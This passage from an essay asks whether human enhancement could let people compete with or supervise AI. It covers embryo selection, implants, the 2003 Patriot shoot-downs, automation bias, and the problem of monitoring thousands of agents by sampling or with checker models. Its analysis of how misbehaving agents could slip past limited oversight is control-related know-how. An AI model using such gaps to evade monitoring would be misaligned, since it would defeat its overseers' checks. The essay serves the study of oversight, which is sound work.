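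Musk's answer to the problem of cost is automation, and it is a good one. At the end of 2025 he said Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026, with almost entirely automated surgery, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. If one robot could perform ten operations a day, 300 days a year, a thousand robots could treat three million people a year. But each person would still have to learn to use the implant, and nobody could copy one user's skill into another's brain.

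Copying software has limits too. Each running copy needs chips and electricity, and all the copies share the same flaws, so an enemy who learns to fool one can fool them all. Differences between people protect against that kind of failure, which is a reason to keep some people involved in important decisions, though they would not need to be augmented.

### Would brain research help AI first?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in a footnote that if scientists began to work out how the brain represents thoughts, AI researchers might use the unfinished findings before anyone could build a better implant. Augmentation research could therefore leave people further behind AI.

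Military technology offers some parallels, since better motors and night-vision sensors help robots and drones as much as they help soldiers. But these are hardware, and the military record contains no evidence that a discovery about thinking has passed from an enhancement program to AI.

AI might also make augmentation advance much faster than it has in the past, which is the best reason not to simply assume that the slow historical trend will continue. OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research in neuroscience, bioengineering and device design, and to interpret the weak, noisy signals that brain devices pick up. But an AI that could transform neuroscience would probably be transforming AI research as well, so people would get better implants only after AI had moved further ahead.

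### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection could in theory improve thinking in rested, healthy people throughout their lives. Parents using in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a score that partly predicts a trait, such as intelligence. The parents can use these scores to choose which embryo to implant.

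In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu estimated that parents who chose among about ten embryos could improve a trait by one standard deviation, or 15 points for IQ. He said that laboratories could already read an embryo's genes but could not yet use them to predict traits accurately. He later co-founded a company that tests embryos.

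A standard formula shows how much depends on that missing step. The expected gain in IQ points is

gain = k × √(R² / 2) × 15

Here k is how far the best embryo in a group typically scores above the group's average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the genetic score can predict. The formula halves R² because siblings have the same two parents, so they show only about half the population's genetic variation.

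| Share of IQ variation predicted (R²) | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 11.0 points | 14.6 points | 23.8 points |

Hsu's estimate matches the bottom row, which assumes that genes explain most of the variation in IQ and that scientists can measure nearly all of their effects. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that the much weaker scores available in 2019 would give a gain of about 2.5 points. Better scores would raise that figure. But the table somewhat overstates the gains, because genetic scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers, and not every embryo leads to a birth.

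Time is a bigger obstacle than the size of the gain, although a gain of 15 points, or even 24, would stay well within the existing human range. A child conceived from a selected embryo in early 2027 would turn 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s, while AI has been making large gains within months.

Implants for children would involve a similar delay. Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to postpone having children until Neuralink or a similar technology can augment their intelligence. He would have to wait for the technology and then for the children to grow up.

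### Gene editing and added brain tissue

Gene editing could go further than embryo selection, because parents can only choose among the embryos they have, while editing could add useful variants that neither parent carries. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, it would take 75 edits to gain 15 points, and each would carry some risk of damaging another gene. Researchers would also have to distinguish the variants that raise intelligence from those that merely tend to occur alongside them.

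In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. The aim was resistance to HIV, not intelligence. Davis and colleagues describe the global outrage that followed and the Chinese government's condemnation of the scientist, but see the case as evidence of weak oversight in China. The twins are now eight, so even if the scientist had known how to edit for intelligence, they would still be in primary school.

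Editing adults' genes would avoid this delay, but it would require a safe way to reach a very large number of brain cells. It might also work less well, because many genes that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is developing.

Adding brain tissue is a more speculative way to enhance adults, but some evidence from animals is encouraging. Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) transplanted human glial progenitor cells, which develop into cells that support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned faster than mice given mouse cells. Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) transplanted small clumps of lab-grown human brain tissue into newborn rats. The tissue grew, connected with the rats' brains and responded when the researchers moved the animals' whiskers.

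Neither experiment gives a basis for estimating a gain in people. The mice received cells from a species with a much more capable brain, and no such donor exists for humans. Both teams operated on newborns, whose brains were still forming connections. An adult would need new tissue that joined existing circuits without disrupting them, and might then need years to learn to use it. Even CX717, a drug and therefore a simpler intervention than implanted tissue, looked promising in monkeys but failed in people.

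### Smarter people and slower AI

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think humanity should augment people. They don't expect augmented people ever to match a superintelligence, but they think smarter people might find a way out of the danger. They also want AI research halted, and call augmentation "no substitute" for that.

To keep up with advancing AI, people would need a new gain from augmentation every few weeks or months. If AI development halted, one gain might be enough, because the problem of making AI safe would still be there when the smarter people were ready to work on it. A small group of them could solve it for everyone, since a proven method would be easy to copy.

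It is less clear that embryo selection would produce such a group. Suppose the parents of 10,000 children used it, and IQ follows a bell curve. Without selection, the expected number of those children with an IQ above 160 would be about 0.3. A 3.6-point gain would raise this to about 0.9, and the 14.6-point gain from near-perfect prediction would raise it to about 12. But by the same calculation, about 250,000 of the eight billion people alive today have an IQ above 160. A government that wanted more people of this ability working on AI safety could do far more by recruiting some of them, and would not have to wait twenty years for children to grow up.

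The case for augmentation during a halt therefore depends on producing people well beyond the current human range, not just more people near the top of it. No method has come close to that. The smarter people would also have to choose to work on safety. If AI companies hired them first, those people could speed up AI progress once the halt ended.

Amodei has proposed slowing AI development rather than halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. His November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, measures to pace the most advanced AI, and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint. He also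 suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

Amodei expects current researchers to make progress during a delay by studying current models, which he considers an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He does not propose using the time for augmentation, and most augmentation methods would take too long. Selecting an embryo and raising the child to adulthood, for example, takes about ten times as long as a two-year delay.

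Amodei also rejects the long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. He thinks it would be infeasible, and undesirable because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes careful developers can build AI safely, in which case people don't need to wait for a smarter generation. Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody currently can. If they are right, a delay of a year or two is far too short, and governments would have to enforce a halt for decades before embryo selection could help.

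Only simpler measures could help people within a year or two. The UK Ministry of Defence study advises armed forces to begin with sleep, nutrition and hydration. It says that armed forces still understand these poorly, and that improving them would bring large benefits across an organization at low cost. Better sleep might help the people who oversee AI, though it would not let anyone compete with it.

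## Whether enhanced people could supervise AI better

Supervising an AI system is a different job from competing with it. Meaningful control requires understanding, time and authority, and a supervisor also needs enough attention to notice that something is wrong. Existing drugs can help a tired supervisor pay attention, but they help much less with understanding and time, and not at all with authority.

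Armed forces have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. One of the best-documented failures involves Patriot, the US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing the British airmen Kevin Main and David Williams and the American Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). American units engaged 11 targets in the whole campaign, nine ballistic missiles and these two aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

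In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, several problems compounded one another, and no single one caused the incident.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how the second happened. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic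 mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to White's F/A-18.

The director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Nothing in Hawley's account suggests that the director was sleepy or slow. A drug that protected memory under stress might have helped, but only if the director had known about the mode in the first place.

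The operators also had the authority to stop the attack, since a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for failing to do so. Hawley considers this unfair. He thinks the board judged with hindsight, and that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

### Attention

After the shoot-downs, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly alert while nothing happens for hours. People who only monitor a system are also slower to notice a fault, and then need time to work out what is going on.

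Caffeine or another stimulant could help a tired supervisor stay alert through long, boring stretches of monitoring, but would do much less for a rested one. Staying alert also doesn't prepare anyone for an emergency, when the operator has to judge quickly what the system has detected and whether it is right.

Hawley describes a slower form of the same problem. Pilots who rely heavily on automated controls get less practice and may lose basic flying skills. A stimulant might help such a pilot notice an emergency sooner, but the pilot would still be out of practice at dealing with it.

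### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley identifies unwarranted trust in Patriot as a major contributor to the 2003 deaths. The Army was very pleased with the system after the 1991 Gulf War. It then cut operators' training and put less experienced crews in charge, although Hawley had warned in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automatic mode.

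The strength of the bias depends partly on the organization. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, another automated air defense system. It concludes that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways. It points to training, processes and policies as influences on the bias, all of which an army can change without using drugs.

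In laboratory experiments, people can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then made the final decision. The table shows how often the AI and the participants were right.

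| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI made 27 mistakes and people using it made 31. Those people must have replaced at least four of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. On the bird task, people using the AI made ten mistakes per 100, compared with 27 for the AI and 19 for people alone.

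Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. If so, a supervisor needs to know the subject well, not just be alert. Stimulants might even make that judgment worse, since people who took them chose more randomly in the knapsack trial and may have been overconfident in the Belgian pilot study.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about people who check AI answers, cites an experiment on three difficult tasks in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data. One might expect people to help most with such cases.

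### Do people and AI do better together?

The hotel and bird results fit a wider pattern. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by a Hedges' g (the SMD corrected for small samples) of 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

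When people were better than the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. This is a bad sign for human supervisors, because AI overtakes people at more tasks every year.

Earlier results gave some reason to think the problem might be temporary. *Confirmation bias* notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in their new analysis of experiments with generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

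The second figure is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Few experiments tested the AI alone, so the figure comes from only 171 results, and the true average could be from 0.18 to 0.52 below the better party. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems must be older than those in use in late 2026.

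People and AI did better when they divided the work between them. The experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause. But the result suggests that the usual arrangement, in which the AI gives its input and a person makes the final decision, may be a poor one. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way, and it is also what many people imagine when they call for human control.

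The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more successful arrangement, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone. The study covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. People and AI made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. If a doctor and a program each miss 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same case only 1% of the time. Augmentation wouldn't obviously add to this benefit, because the benefit comes from people differing from the machine and doesn't require them to be faster.

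Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of supervision. Suppose a supervisor wrongly blocks 40 harmless actions, at a cost of $1,000 each, and stops one that would have cost $1 million. The supervisor has made 39 more mistakes than the machine would have made alone, but has saved a net $960,000. Most of these experiments could not show such a benefit, because they used ordinary tasks with no rare disaster to prevent.

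Some people may also be better than others at working with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) cites earlier research in which good collaboration depended on an accurate understanding of the system's knowledge and abilities. An organization could teach supervisors this understanding or select people who already have it.

### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

Even an expert supervisor can run out of time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents ran at once in the successful group, and they reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

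Suppose a supervisor wanted to spend one minute on each agent. The time needed would be

10,000 minutes / 60 ≈ 167 hours

A supervisor who was 20% faster would need

167 / 1.2 ≈ 139 hours

Even without sleeping, both supervisors would still be checking long after the agents had finished. Working eight-hour days, a supervisor would have about 29 hours during the run, enough to check 1,760 agents, or 2,112 with the enhancement. Checking all the agents in that time would take six ordinary supervisors or five enhanced ones. A 20% gain in a rested person's speed, far more than any stimulant has reliably produced, would therefore let the company hire one fewer supervisor.

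A minute per agent would also reveal very little. While solving the problem, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, or about 510 a minute. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading all of them would take about 740 years. Someone who read 20% faster would need about 620 years.

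OpenAI's staff made a few large decisions, such as moving agents to Navier–Stokes after others had solved a related problem, but didn't try to read everything the agents produced. They used another AI tool to pick out the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working "largely autonomously".

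The staff could also have a computer check the result, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. But a valid proof doesn't show whether the agents behaved acceptably while finding it. For that, OpenAI monitored the agents and isolated them from outside systems. Most work, such as advising a patient or planning an attack, has no equivalent of Lean.

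### Changing the system instead of the supervisor

Slowing the agents would help more than speeding up the supervisor. At half speed, the run would take 176 hours and one person could check twice as many agents, while the 20% enhancement would raise that number by only a fifth. Amodei's proposed wait between models would similarly give people more time.

Slower operation is not always possible, however. Operators cannot delay an incoming ballistic missile, and Hawley says the engagement is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Patriot also shows that a delay can fail to prevent an error when people misunderstand the system. Putting the launchers on standby created a pause, but the director ended it with an order that had an unintended effect.

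A supervisor could also check fewer agents. Looking at one in ten for a minute each would take about 17 hours. If ten of the 10,000 agents were misbehaving, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A supervisor who was 20% faster could check 1,200 in the same time, raising the chance to 72%. This gain is useful only if a minute is enough to recognize the problem. Sampling is better at detecting common faults than rare ones. If 50 agents were misbehaving, the ordinary supervisor would have a more than 99% chance of checking at least one of them, but if only one were misbehaving, the chance would be 10%.

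AI tools could direct the supervisor's attention more efficiently. If a checking program flagged the most suspicious 1% of agents, the supervisor could spend ten minutes on each of those 100 in the same 17 hours. No known drug gives a person ten times as long to think about each case. But the supervisor would never see what the checker missed, and a checker built from the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. The supervisor may also trust the checker too much, which would be another case of automation bias.

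Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, proposes a way to reduce that risk. An AI tool would set out the evidence for and against each option and leave the conclusion to the person, rather than recommend an answer and defend it. This could keep supervisors thinking, but the paper offers design principles and reports no trial. Weighing the evidence would also take supervisors longer than approving a recommendation, so the approach suits a few important decisions better than thousands of small ones.

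People may supervise AI least reliably when its work is hardest to check. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that do research on making models safer. The company considers this research comparatively safe to automate because an objective test shows whether a fix works. It warns that on tasks without such a test, flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. Better tests would therefore reduce the need for more capable supervisors.

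Authority to stop a system is the one requirement that augmentation can't affect. After the second Patriot shoot-down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. The units fired no more missiles during the invasion. The order worked immediately, without operators having to become more alert or understand the software better.

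It also left the troops Patriot was protecting more exposed, because there is often too little time to ask for approval before a ballistic missile lands. Hawley says it was lucky that no more missiles arrived. Stopping a system is much less risky when it can safely do nothing. If OpenAI had stopped its agents after 50 hours, the main loss would have been a delayed proof. Legal power to halt AI is therefore most useful in research and development, where a pause seldom puts anyone in immediate danger.

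### Which judgments people should keep

If supervisors can make only a few decisions, they should concentrate on those where people still have better judgment than AI and a mistake would waste a lot of later work. Choosing which research to pursue is a good candidate.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and almost all the other models were too close to that for the difference to mean much.

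The comparison favors people in some ways. The "right" answer is a human expert's preference, so the test can't show whether the preferred research would have worked better. *TASTE* also uses only pairs that an expert judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 77% is an estimate from comparing the expert's choices with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that expert. With only 92 pairs, the model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

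The result still matters for control. If people want AI to pursue research they would approve of, a model that often fails to predict their choices shouldn't make those choices alone. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives some support from a different test, in which 14 models averaged about 51% accuracy on two sets of research choices, although there is no human score for comparison.

The human scores in *TASTE* also suggest a way to improve supervisors without augmentation. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time at first, and 49% of the time after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. But agreement was 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in only 65 of 353 comparisons. The experts were most useful when they could tell which of their own judgments to trust, so a stimulant that made people overconfident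 could make them worse supervisors.

The human lead may not last. Fable 5 scored 48% when it thought briefly and 60% when it thought for longer. It scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Some models erred because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Developers could probably correct this bias.

### Should a person be in every decision?

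Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that requiring a person to control every decision creates a false sense of security and can cause more accidents by overloading people who are already under stress. During an F/A-18's catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, for example, the Navy tells the pilot not to touch the control stick, because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still watches the launch closely and remains responsible.

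Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he also accepts near-complete automation in some situations. If an enemy fired many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support the same view for routine decisions that AI makes better than people do.

US policy leaves room for this by calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over military AI, including autonomous weapons, without requiring a person to approve every action. Kahn defends the wording because it covers many kinds of systems and keeps people responsible for what those systems do.

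Flexible wording can let weak supervision pass as human control, though. For about 20 years, air defense systems had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that Hawley says nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials insisted that they met the requirement even when they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He regards a system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control.

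The best reply to Kahn is that the catapult is an unusually easy case. The launch is short, the Navy repeats it constantly, and engineers know what the aircraft should do. War is often much less predictable. The engineers who designed Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit. The same approach proved dangerous lower down, where friendly aircraft were flying. A machine's good performance in one setting is weak evidence that it can work unsupervised in another.

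Koon also worries that if an AI does better than people by one narrow measure, an organization may use that success to justify giving it more decisions. If the measure leaves out something important, such as fairness to the people affected, there may eventually be nobody left in the process who would notice.

These replies are good reasons to keep people in charge, but not to have them approve every action. Kahn is right about routine decisions that machines have been shown to make better than people. People are more useful when they decide where a system may operate, what it may do without asking and when to stop it. Hawley would also have them practice on difficult cases and build trust in a system gradually, from experience. Supervisors who make a few such decisions a day can usually sleep before making them, which removes the main reason to take a stimulant.
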